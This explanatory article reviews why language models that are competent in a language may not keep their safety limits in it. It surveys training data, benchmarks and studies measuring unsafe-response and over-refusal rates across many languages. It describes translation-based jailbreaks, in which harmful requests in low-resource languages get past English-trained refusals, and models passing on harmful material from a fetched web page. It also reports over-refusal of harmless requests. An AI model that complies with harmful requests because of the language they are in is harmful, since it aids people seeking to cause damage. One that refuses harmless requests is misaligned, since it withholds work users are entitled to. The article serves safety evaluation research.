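# Capability and safety across languages: why a model that performs well in a language may not keep its limits in it

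## Background: how models learn languages and how they learn limits

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants built on such models answer questions in dozens of languages. Their developers also train them to keep limits: to decline requests for help with serious harm, to put the instructions of the business that runs the assistant above the user's, and to avoid misleading people. Developers teach languages and limits at different points in training, from different material, and the two sets of material need not cover the same languages. A model that is good at Swahili may therefore fail to keep its limits in Swahili.

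### Two stages of training

In pretraining, developers gather an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This requires no human labelling. To predict the next word of a Thai news story well, a model must learn Thai spelling, grammar and a fair number of facts. Language competence (how well a model understands and produces a language, measured on tasks with no safety content) therefore comes mainly from this stage.

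Apertus, a family of models from Swiss public institutions, is a convenient example because its developers publish their training data, which few others do. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they pretrained the first version on 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data not in English.

A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or decline them. Developers train it to do both in later stages, using far less data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the higher-rated answer becomes more likely relative to the other. Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that this alignment work shapes behaviour for "helpfulness, honesty, safety, and refusal". Safety training here means the part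 of these later stages that teaches a model what to refuse, whom to obey and how to be honest. In practice, developers mix it with training on chat, mathematics and code.

Safety data made up a small part of fine-tuning for the successor model. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists about 3.7 million text conversations for fine-tuning, of which 13,765, or under 0.4%, come from a dedicated safety dataset. Preference training then drew on 245,898 prompts, some about safety and many about reasoning, code or everyday chat. For the larger of the two Apertus 1.5 models, a judge model (a language model that grades another model's answers) scored ready-made answers from one to five for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the team paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst. The smaller model also went through a short final stage on values. It answered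 a prompt, a judge model compared the answer with the project's published charter and wrote feedback, and training moved the smaller model towards the answer it would be more likely to give if it had seen that feedback. This stage used 8,354 prompts from a dataset whose name includes the tag "en", for English.

These counts miss some safety-related examples in the general chat data. Even so, the safety data is tiny compared with trillions of tokens, and the effect of so few examples can be fragile. When Xu and colleagues added conversation-style data near the end of pretraining, benchmark scores rose. Repeating that data five times raised scores further but made safety behaviour worse. They attribute the decline to overfitting, meaning that the model learned the particular examples in the small refusal subsets too closely.

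### Why the stages can cover different languages

Pretraining can use almost any existing text, but safety training needs people to write harmful requests and good replies to them, which is much harder to do in a hundred languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) lists the obstacles. Native speakers willing to do this unpleasant work are expensive and slow to recruit. Machine translation of English examples misses local ones, such as a slur or an extremist group known only in one country. Well-aligned models also tend to refuse to translate harmful prompts for a training set.

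Language coverage shrinks at each step. The first Apertus used data in 1,811 languages in pretraining and 149 in the later stages, which is still unusually broad. The later-stage data in a language may be ordinary question-and-answer material with no refusals. Open safety datasets are mostly in English. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of 144 open safety datasets from June 2018 to December 2024, reports a "clear lack of non-English datasets". *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 113 of 144 surveyed datasets, or 78.5%, are in English only.

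Even multilingual safety datasets can contain little material in a given language. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 datasets separately for Hausa, Swahili and French. They warn that a collection advertised as having 14 languages and 20,000 examples may hold only a few hundred machine-translated prompts for a given low-resource language, all checked by one person. They found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. Developers who lack examples in a language have to hope for cross-lingual transfer, in which behaviour learned from examples in one language appears in another.

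A high-resource language has a lot of text available for training and a low-resource language has little, but the line between them is a convention. A common rule counts a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. By that rule, Swahili is in the same class as Hausa. Other researchers put Swahili in a middle tier because it has a great many speakers and more curated datasets than Hausa. Onuoha and colleagues do the same, while acknowledging the disagreement. The term "low-resource" may therefore cover different languages in different papers. The rule also measures web text, which is pretraining material, so a language with many web pages can still have few safety examples.

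### How much safety research looks beyond English

Research on the safety of language models also focuses mainly on English. In the best-known count of this research, *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), Yong, Ermis and colleagues collected papers from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics between 2020 and 2024 whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety". They annotated nearly 300 by hand and dropped 28% as unrelated to the safety of language models. Among the rest, English-only papers outnumbered all others every year, by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024.

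That widening is partly due to the field's growth, since an absolute lead tends to grow along with the total. The comparison between languages is more informative, with English appearing nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. Languages other than English mostly appeared in broad comparisons that left little room for any one of them. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never named the language they studied, so a reader could easily take their findings as true of language models in general.

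Yong and colleagues also examined 24 top-ranking models with published system reports. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and adversarial testing, though developers may do such work without reporting it. The survey's keyword search would miss a paper on toxicity that never uses the word "safe", and the survey leaves out the big machine-learning conferences. Leaving them out probably makes safety research look more linguistically diverse than it is, because Yong and colleagues chose the venues they considered to have the most linguistically diverse work.

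A newer review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), began with roughly 1,500 papers and kept 50 that dealt with safety in multilingual or low-resource settings. Its search excluded English-only work from the start, so it cannot show whether the ratio has improved since 2024. It does show that there is enough research on these settings to review separately, though it concludes that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than those of other multilingual regions.

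### System prompts and refusals

A system prompt is text that a developer, or a business using the developer's model, places before the conversation to set the model's role and rules. A library might use one to limit its assistant to questions about the catalogue. The model receives everything as one long string, so special markers have to show who wrote each part. Apertus 1.5's training format includes an explicit empty slot when a conversation has no system prompt, so that nothing a user types can end up there. Training is supposed to teach the model to rank the system prompt above the user's messages, an ordering called the instruction hierarchy.

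A refusal is a reply that declines a request, and the refusal boundary separates the requests a model declines from those it answers. A model can err by answering a request it should have declined or by declining a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. The same training data can contain both errors. Xu and colleagues found that the safety dataset they had borrowed contained refusals of innocent prompts and sometimes harmful replies to dangerous ones. They had another model write new answers and a judge model check them.

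Harmful and harmless requests often look almost alike. Neuwinger and colleagues build test prompts that reflect this. They take a harmful English request, remove the few words that make it harmful, translate the rest, and fill the gap with either a harmful or a harmless term in the new language. Telling the two versions apart can depend on one noun. A model that handles the language's grammar well but doesn't know that noun could comply with the harmful request or refuse the harmless one.

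### How researchers score competence

Most competence scores come from multiple-choice exams. The usual starting point is MMLU, an English test of 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. *Testing AI Performance in Multiple Languages* (Makaryan, 2024) reports that OpenAI hired professional translators to put MMLU's test questions into 14 languages; developers call the result MMMLU. Global MMLU covers 42 languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, through a mix of professional, volunteer and machine translation. A shorter edition, described on Cohere's *Global MMLU* page, has 6,000 human-verified samples in 23 languages.

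Translated questions can still require knowledge taught in American schools. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, had annotators examine 2,850 of the English originals and found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that depended on geography, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. This also affects comparisons between models, because the ranking of the 14 models they tested changed more on the culture-bound questions than on the neutral ones. A low score in Yoruba may therefore reflect weak Yoruba, a poor translation or limited knowledge of US history, and the total score doesn't separate these causes.

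*MILU* (Verma, Khan and colleagues, 2024) contains about 79,000 questions in ten Indian languages and English, mostly from real Indian examinations, with about a quarter translated from English to fill gaps. The questions cover state history, festivals and local law alongside science. Open models can pass without writing a sentence. For a question x with possible answers a₁ to a₄, the scoring program computes log P(aᵢ | x), the log-probability that the model assigns to each answer given the question, by adding up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. The answer with the highest total counts as the model's choice.

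*The Belebele Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tests only reading. It has 900 four-option questions about short passages, and human translators put them into 122 language variants. These are parallel prompts (the same request in different languages, with its meaning held fixed), so a drop in score from one language to another is easier to interpret. The researchers wrote questions that don't need outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning. Random guessing scores 25% on average, and a simple program that only looked at which words occurred scored 28%.

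A good score on any of these exams is evidence that a model understands a language. It is weaker evidence that the model can write the language fluently, hold a long conversation in it, or follow slang and spelling as people actually use them. These exams do not test whether a model refuses harmful requests.

### How researchers score safety

Safety tests usually produce two rates:

- **Unsafe-response rate:** harmful requests that received a harmful answer, divided by all harmful requests. Many papers call it the attack success rate.
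- **Over-refusal rate:** harmless requests that the model declined, divided by all harmless requests.

Neither the rate of unsafe responses nor the rate of over-refusal means much alone, because a program that refused every request would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second.

Human raters can judge which answers were harmful, but a test in 60 languages needs speakers of all 60, so researchers mostly use a judge model, whose reliability may vary by language. People also disagree with the labels on the test prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues had safety experts with native or fluent command of 11 languages review a sample of their prompts. The experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They often rejected a "harmless" label because the softened or fictional version of a prompt still read as harmful. Neuwinger and colleagues accept that their over-refusal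 figures may be too high because some of those refusals were arguably correct.

An average over languages can also hide a model's poor performance in one of them. Yong and colleagues reanalyzed older results for four models of the 2023 generation, scored for harmlessness in up to ten languages. Vicuna, an open model, averaged 69.3 out of 100 but scored only 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT had the highest average, but its score in its worst language was lower than that of Google's PaLM-2 in its own worst language.

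*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticizes existing multilingual benchmarks for measuring safety only by whether the model refuses. A model that agrees with a user's dangerous premise, such as that a medicine is safe at ten times the dose, can do harm even if the user asked for nothing forbidden. The paper also warns that tests can mistake bad grammar for safety. If a model cannot understand a harmful request in Hausa, or cannot write a usable reply, its answer is harmless only because its Hausa is poor. Unless the judge counts these answers separately, they lower the unsafe-response rate, which could rise again when the model's Hausa improves.

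## Does skill in a language imply safety in it?

A developer that trains refusals mostly in English and then releases a model in dozens of languages is relying on an inference, whether or not anyone there has spelled it out:

1. The model understands requests in language L.
2. The model's limits depend on the meaning of a request and not on its wording.
3. Therefore the model's limits hold in L.

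People work roughly this way. Someone who learned in English not to help a stranger poison a neighbour would not have to learn it again in Swahili. The argument fits language models less well. The claim about understanding is true of some models and false of others, the claim about meaning is at best partly true, and the conclusion can be false even when both claims are true.

### Does the model understand the request?

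In a modest sense, a model understands a request if it can correctly state the request's goal. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, translated harmful requests into six languages and asked ten models to summarise the goal of each in English. In the four languages with little text on the web (Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole), the six larger or commercial models recovered between 60.1% and 94.7% of the goals, depending on the language and the group of models. For the best of them, the claim that models understand the requests is close to true even in languages that developers rarely test.

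The same experiment tested four small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They recovered 99.2% of the goals in English but only 10.0% to 48.4% in the four lower-resource languages. Small open models are cheap to run, so they are a natural choice for a local business or charity that wants an assistant in Igbo.

Exam scores can also overstate a strong model's skill. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) describes a harder test, in which a model translates text through a series of languages and back, and a judge model scores how well the result preserves the original. Google's Gemini-3-Flash averaged 93.0 on series of high-resource languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 79.0 to 27.8. The test requires writing as well as reading, and errors accumulate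 with each translation, so it probably understates how well these models read. Still, GPT-OSS-120B's 51-point fall is hard to reconcile with roughly equal skill in high- and low-resource languages.

A competence score is also an average over a whole language, but a model's limits have to work on each request. A model that understands nine in ten harmful requests can't apply its limits to the tenth, which may contain slang or a drug name that no exam covers.

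### Do limits respond to meaning?

There is decent evidence that a model's limits are more than a list of English phrases that set off a refusal, which they might be if they did not depend on meaning. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 configurations (a model together with its sampling settings) on harmful requests in ten languages. Models that refused one kind of harm generally refused the others too, and a single statistical factor, more than seven times the size of the next, accounted for much of the pattern. On a second set of requests the ratio was only 3.3, barely above the usual cut-off of 3. This looks like a general disposition to refuse across topics, but it need not extend across languages.

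The best evidence that safety transfers across languages comes from work by Wang and colleagues, which *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) summarises. They found that an internal signal for refusal, taken from English prompts alone, carried over to 14 languages. Two recent models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also had perfect safety scores in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a regularly updated safety test, both on the English prompts and on the full set in four languages.

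However, *When Safety Speaks a Language* concludes that refusal is independent of language only in certain model designs. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* reports that English-only safety training did not ensure safety in other languages, even for the same categories of harm, and that safety carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. If a model's limits depended only on meaning, similarity between languages would matter only where it helped the model understand.

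An experiment by Nawal and colleagues tests this more directly, because it keeps the request in English and changes only the language of the answer. Each model received a harmful request and the address of a web page that gave direct help with it. The model could fetch the page, which the researchers had translated, and then had to answer either in English or in the page's language. Four commercial models produced harmful answers 12.3 percentage points more often when they had to answer in Chinese or Hindi than in English (95% interval 9.2 to 15.5). Across all the languages, 52% of the answers that became harmful in the page's language had been refusals in English. The request and the page were the same in both conditions, so if the models' limits depended only on what the user wanted, the rate of harmful answers should not have changed.

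Oddly, harm rose by only 1.4 points when the required language was Igbo or Swahili, with an interval that includes zero, so scarcity of training text cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-4.1 became much less harmful in Swahili, which offset increases in the other three models. The overall result still counts against the claim that a model's limits depend on the meaning of the text regardless of its language.

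### From understanding to refusing

Even if a model understands Swahili perfectly and its limits respond to meaning, it still has to act on what it has understood, and there is good evidence that models often don't. In Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones, although their internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. The size of the drop varied a great deal between models. Google's Gemma-2-9B fell from 94.5% to 70.3%, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B from 85.6% to 28.8%.

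Those figures count only refusals, so the remaining replies include both harmful answers and failed ones. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a clearer case, in which a Mistral model complied with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. To write such an answer, the model must have understood the request.

A model must understand a request to refuse it deliberately, but understanding alone does not make it refuse. It usually also needs that understanding to give a harmful answer that is useful. A model that cannot read a request for a fraud scheme in Lao cannot recognize the harm and refuse, nor can it write a good scheme in Lao. A model with better Lao could do either, and which it does depends on its safety training and how far that training carries over to Lao.

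At best, the inference from skill to safety shows that a model is as safe in L as it is in English, which may not be very safe. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.64 out of 1 both in English and on the multilingual set, so its limits carried over along with their gaps. Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of their 61 model configurations did worst in English.

### Four cases

A harmful request can end in four ways, depending on whether the model understands it and whether the reply does harm.

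| | Harmless reply | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Model understands the request** | Understood and refused | Understood and answered harmfully |
| **Model does not understand it** | Not understood and harmless | Not understood and harmful by accident |

The unsafe-response rate is calculated from the total of the right-hand column, so it doesn't distinguish between the rows. Only "understood and refused", which includes replies that recognise the harm and offer a safe alternative, is evidence that the model has kept a limit. "Not understood and harmless" covers incomprehension, including replies too badly written to be useful.

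Incomprehension can account for most of a small model's good safety score in a low-resource language. Nawal and colleagues had a judge model sort harmless answers to translated requests into refusals, failures to produce a usable answer, and answers that the first judge should perhaps have marked as harmful. Among the small open models, refusals made up 70.1% of the harmless answers in English, 27.3% in Igbo and 23.3% in Lao. Failures rose from 23.8% in English to about 71% in both Igbo and Lao. For the commercial models, refusal was the largest category in every language, ranging from 65.6% of harmless answers in Igbo to 92.2% in Hindi. No human checked this sorting, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the differences are too large for modest errors to remove.

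Zhang and colleagues found that models rarely failed to understand prompts. They suspected this problem in only one of the five commercial model families they tested, xAI's Grok, and their audit found a rate of 2.2%. Correcting for it changed the unsafe-response rate by less than one percentage point. The two findings are compatible because Zhang and colleagues tested no small open models.

*TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, distinguishes safety from skill by counting refusals, harmful answers and "deflections" (irrelevant or incoherent replies) separately. Igbo had many more deflections than Chichewa, although both are in the benchmark's lowest resource tier. Ranking the two languages by harmful answers alone would partly measure how often the model failed to give a relevant, coherent reply.

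Accidental harm was common in one setting. When the small open models in Nawal and colleagues' experiment could not summarise a request in a lower-resource language, 53.7% of their answers to it were still harmful, compared with 71.0% for requests they could summarise (both figures exclude requests to reproduce copyrighted text). Models probably gave harmful answers to requests they could not summarise because the web page was in English and already contained the harmful material, so they could pass it on without understanding what the user wanted. Some of this harm may not have been accidental, since a model could fail the summary task and still understand the request when answering it. Accidental harm should be rarer in an ordinary chat, where there is no page to copy from, but none of these experiments measured it.

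### A worked example

Suppose testers put 100 harmful requests to a model in one language. The model understands 75, of which it refuses 60 and answers 15. It gives muddled, harmless replies to the other 25, so its unsafe-response rate is 15%.

The developer then adds more text in that language to pretraining without changing the safety training. The new version understands 95 of the 100 requests. It still refuses 80% of the requests it understands, so it gives 76 refusals and 19 harmful answers. The unsafe-response rate has risen from 15% to 19% because the model understands more of the requests.

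In general, let c be the share of requests the model understands, h₁ the share of those that get a harmful answer, and h₀ the share of the misunderstood requests that get one. The unsafe-response rate U is then

U = c·h₁ + (1 − c)·h₀.

If c rises by Δc and nothing else changes, U rises by Δc·(h₁ − h₀). In the example, that is 0.20 × (0.20 − 0), or four percentage points. Greater competence therefore raises the measured harm whenever understood requests get harmful answers more often than misunderstood ones. At the rates for the small open models in the web-page experiment, 71.0% and 53.7%, each ten-point gain in understanding would add about 1.7 points of harm. This estimate is rough because the requests a model misunderstands may differ in other ways from those it understands.

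To keep harmful answers at 15 after the upgrade, the hypothetical model would have to refuse 80 of the 95 requests it understands, or 84%. If it refused 90%, harmful answers would drop below ten. Greater competence therefore does not have to make a model more dangerous, but safety training has to improve to keep the number of harmful answers from rising.

The same arithmetic distorts comparisons between languages. If the original model understands all 100 requests in English and refuses 80% of them, it gives 20 harmful answers, five more than in its weaker language. A tester who looked only at the totals would conclude that the model was safer in the weaker language.

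Nawal and colleagues found something close to this in real models: small open models looked safer in four lower-resource languages than in English without refusing more often. Their average rate of harmful answers was 64.3% in English and 52.7% in the other four languages. The researchers estimate that refusals stayed at about 25% of all answers. Failures to produce a usable answer rose from 8.2% to 22.0%.

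### A small test in six languages

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested one model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English collection. A translation program put the requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and a small judge model, Llama-Guard-3-1B, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The test takes about two hours to repeat on a laptop.

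A quarter of the requests asked for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, and Gaikwad dropped these from the results. The model reproduced lyrics in English but not in Yoruba, because it could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics at all. Counting the Yoruba answers as safe would have treated the model's lack of skill as evidence of safety.

That left 75 requests per language. None of the English requests got an unsafe answer. The other five languages had 35 unsafe answers out of 375 (9.3%): five in Tagalog, seven each in Hindi and Yoruba, and eight each in Swahili and Bengali. Of those 35, 24 were answers to "contextual" requests, which include a passage of background text and made up 25 of the 75 requests in each language.

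Six unsafe answers out of 25 contextual requests in Yoruba give a rate of 24%, with a 95% interval from 11.5% to 43.4%. The English rate of zero on the contextual requests is compatible with a true rate of up to 13.3%. Because these intervals are wide, Gaikwad relies on the pooled comparison, for which a one-sided test gives p = 0.0013. That p-value is probably too low, since the 375 requests are the same 75 in five translations and the test treats them as independent.

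The judge is a bigger worry because no speaker of any of the languages checked its labels, and it could err in either direction if it handles Yoruba poorly. Gaikwad partly checked the translations by keeping only requests on which two translation programs roughly agreed, and the rates moved by at most 2.4 points. Gaikwad suggests reading the results as a lower bound, because machine translation loses the local phrasing that tends to defeat English-trained safeguards, but the data can't support that reading when the judge is unchecked.

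The test also doesn't show which of the four cases the answers belong to, because Gaikwad did not measure whether the model understood the requests. Dropping the lyrics removed one obvious source of incomprehension, but the model may also have failed to understand some of the requests behind the 68 Yoruba answers labelled safe. The test does show fairly convincingly that this model's clean record in English did not carry over to five other languages.

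### The 2023 findings and later models

Gaikwad contrasts the 9.3% with a much larger number from late 2023 and suggests that multilingual safety training has narrowed the gap. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) reported that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to under 1% of requests in English. Across four low-resource languages, it gave a harmful answer to 79% of requests in at least one language, and to between 16% and 53% in each language separately. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that unsafe answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

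The 79% is the share of requests that drew a harmful answer in at least one of four languages, while Gaikwad's 9.3% is an average over single languages, so the two aren't fairly comparable. Both tests include Hindi and Bengali. GPT-4's rates in 2023 were 6.5% in Hindi and 13.3% in Bengali, and Llama-3.1-8B's were 9.3% and 10.7%. Most of the apparent progress disappears in this comparison, but the models and requests differ, so it doesn't rule out improvement.

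Better evidence of progress comes from *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a study mainly about Korean that also repeated the test by Deng and colleagues on 13 newer models. The average unsafe-response rate was 24.5% in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a gap of 2.3 points that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had slightly lower unsafe-response rates in the low-resource languages. The summary in *ROK-FORTRESS* reports a gap within one point of zero for every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the paper also lists a gap of 2.8 points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

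The gap has not closed in every model. It was 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3, 9.4 for the Korean model EXAONE 3.5-7.8B and 17.4 for Llama-3.1-8B, the widest gap among the 13 models. Gaikwad's result comes from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. It shows that skill in a language does not guarantee safety in it, but it is a poor guide to how the leading models behave.

The figures published for newer models do not always show whether a model that is skilled in a language is also safe in it. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, pools its results for harmful requests across seven languages, none of them low-resource.

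Near-zero gaps may also depend on the task. The four commercial models that Nawal and colleagues tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, understood most of the translated requests. Once they had fetched the harmful web page, 46.5% of their answers were harmful for requests in English, 67.2% for requests in Chinese or Hindi, and 60.7% for requests in the four lower-resource languages. These models are somewhat older than the best performers in *ROK-FORTRESS*, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

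## Refusing harmful requests: results by language

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026, reports exam results in 42 languages and refusal results in seven. Outside researchers have tested refusals in many more languages, mostly on older or smaller models, and some report gaps of 20 points or more between English and other languages. These results mostly come from different languages, models and tests, so they conflict less than they appear to.

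### Developers' own figures

Anthropic measures competence with Global MMLU and MILU, the translated exam and the Indian exam described earlier. To test refusals, it sends single harmful requests from 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It reports the share of answers that did not help with the harm, which is 100% minus the unsafe-response rate. It runs this test through the API (which businesses use to build their own products) with no system prompt, and again on claude.ai, the consumer site, where the system prompt includes safety instructions.

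| Model | Global MMLU, 42 languages (%) | MILU, 11 languages (%) | Harmless answers, API, 7 languages (%) | Harmless answers, claude.ai, 7 languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.0 | 93.0 | 94.67 | 99.53 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.6 | 92.9 | 96.94 | 99.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.5 | 92.1 | 96.34 | 98.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 96.67 | 99.20 |

Fable 5.1 has the best exam scores of the four and the lowest rate of harmless answers on the API. Anthropic attributes most of the model's shortfall against Opus 5 to requests about illegal drugs, where it tended to decline the explicit request but then give related practical detail. Anthropic also deliberately grades these answers strictly. The published figures don't show whether language contributed to the shortfall, because every number in the table is an average over languages. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026)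 for Claude Opus 5 also pools results from the same seven languages.

The overall rates limit how high the rate in any one language could be. Suppose each of the seven languages supplied the same number of requests. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 5.33% of requests on the API, so the rate in one language could be as high as 37% if the other six had none. On claude.ai the overall rate was 0.47%, so no language could be above 3.3%. The claude.ai result is therefore good evidence that harmful answers are rare in all seven languages. The API result is weaker evidence, but it is more relevant to a company in Delhi that builds a Hindi assistant on the API and writes its own system prompt.

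The other languages in the exams have no refusal results. Of the eleven languages in MILU, only Hindi and English are in the refusal test. Yoruba isn't in the refusal test either, and Anthropic publishes only the average Global MMLU score over all 42 languages, so a Yoruba speaker can't look up how often Fable 5.1 refuses harmful requests in Yoruba or how well it performs in the language.

Differences of about one percentage point between system cards also mean little. Claude Fable 5 scored 98.51% on claude.ai in Anthropic's July card and 99.54% in September's, and the company attributes such changes to routine updates of the test.

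Other developers make similar choices about languages. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a refusal test of thousands of queries in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian, languages that all have a great deal of text online. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that the open model gpt-oss-120b, at its highest reasoning setting, scores 83.6% in Chinese, 82.2% in Hindi and 80.9% in Bengali on MMMLU, the professionally translated version of the same exam. Anyone can download gpt-oss, so outside researchers have been able to supply the matching refusal results.

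### Open models, one language at a time

Neuwinger and colleagues translated a standard set of harmful requests, the WildGuard test, into many languages and measured how often eight open models responded unsafely. The table shows some of their results.

| Unsafe responses (%) | gpt-oss | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B | Llama-70B | Olmo-32B | Apertus-70B | Apertus 1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
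| English | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 11.9 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Dutch | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 8.2 | 12.2 | 1.7 |
| Chinese | 0.4 | 0.2 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 1.3 |
| Bengali | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 6.8 | 15.6 | 10.8 | 2.3 |
| Albanian | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 17.6 | 19.5 | 3.5 |
| Amharic | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |

gpt-oss is a rare case in which competence and safety can be compared within the same language. At the highest reasoning setting, its exam scores in Chinese and Bengali are within three points of each other for both model sizes, and its unsafe-response rate is 0.4% in both languages. Qwen-27B has similarly low rates. On this set of requests, both models keep their limits in every language shown.

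The rates for Olmo-32B and Apertus-70B are both more than four times as high in Albanian as in English. Llama-70B's rate is instead higher in English, at 11.9%, than in Dutch, at 1.2%. Poor comprehension is unlikely to explain this difference, since a Llama model of this size handles Dutch well.

Olmo's 3.9% in Amharic probably reflects a failure to understand the language more than intact limits, given how much its limits weaken in Albanian and Bengali. Neuwinger and colleagues calculate the rates only from responses they could score. Apertus-70B got stuck repeating itself on most Amharic prompts, so its 9.0% comes from the unrepresentative minority of answers that remained.

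The later Apertus release suggests that a developer can close much of the gap. In Chinese, the first 8-billion-parameter Apertus gave unsafe answers to 15.0% of requests, and its successor did so for 1.3%. The rate fell from 13.0% to 3.5% in Albanian, but only from 7.8% to 6.7% in Amharic.

Very small models can be much less safe in some languages than in others. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026), Meta's Llama-3.2-1B was given the same 313 harmful requests in each language. It gave 6 unsafe answers in English, 31 in Vietnamese, 69 in Thai, 149 in Japanese and 179 in Bengali. The web has far more text in Japanese than in Thai or Vietnamese, so the amount of text available is a poor predictor of safety here. *All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four models of that period, all of them less safe outside English, and also listed Japanese among the three worst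 languages, along with Bengali and Hindi.

Two models of about the same size can also respond differently to the same translated test. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in English and 11 other languages. The Llama model refused 97.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish, and the drop was statistically significant in nine of the 11 languages. The Qwen model's refusal rate stayed about level. But the same model refused only 28.8% of harmful requests in the low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues tested, so its apparent stability must depend on which languages or prompts the testers choose.

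Averages over several languages make the gaps look smaller than they are. *AIR-BENCH Live* compares scores on English prompts with scores on a full set in four languages. For the 12 models that did not already have perfect scores, the mean drop was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest drop was for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.65 to 0.53. But a quarter of the full set is in English, so the model must have averaged about 0.49 in the other three languages, a drop of 0.16.

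### Ten models in 79 languages

In the broadest recent test, *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) put harmful requests to ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Averaged over languages, each model gave unsafe answers to between 21.9% and 44.4% of the translated requests that it had handled safely in English.

These are not ordinary unsafe-response rates, because Migone counts only requests that the model handled safely in English:

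b = (requests with a safe answer in English and an unsafe answer in language L) ÷ (requests with a safe answer in English).

Suppose a model receives 100 requests in English and answers 80 safely. When the requests are translated into a second language, it answers 24 of those 80 unsafely, along with 18 of the other 20. The overall unsafe-response rate is 20% in English and 42% in the second language. Migone's measure counts only the 80 requests answered safely in English, which gives 24 ÷ 80, or 30%. This separates harm that appears with translation from harm that was already present in English.

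The measure makes results look worse than a plain comparison would, for two reasons. First, it can't be negative, because it leaves out requests that a model handled unsafely in English but safely in translation. It would not show Llama-70B's better record in Dutch, or that Zhang and colleagues found 22 of 61 configurations more vulnerable in English. Second, it rises above zero whenever a model's answers vary by chance. If a model gave a harmful answer to any request one time in ten, whatever the language, it would give harmful answers in the second language to about a tenth of the requests it had handled safely in English. Zero is therefore the wrong baseline, although chance is unlikely to explain rates as high as 44%.

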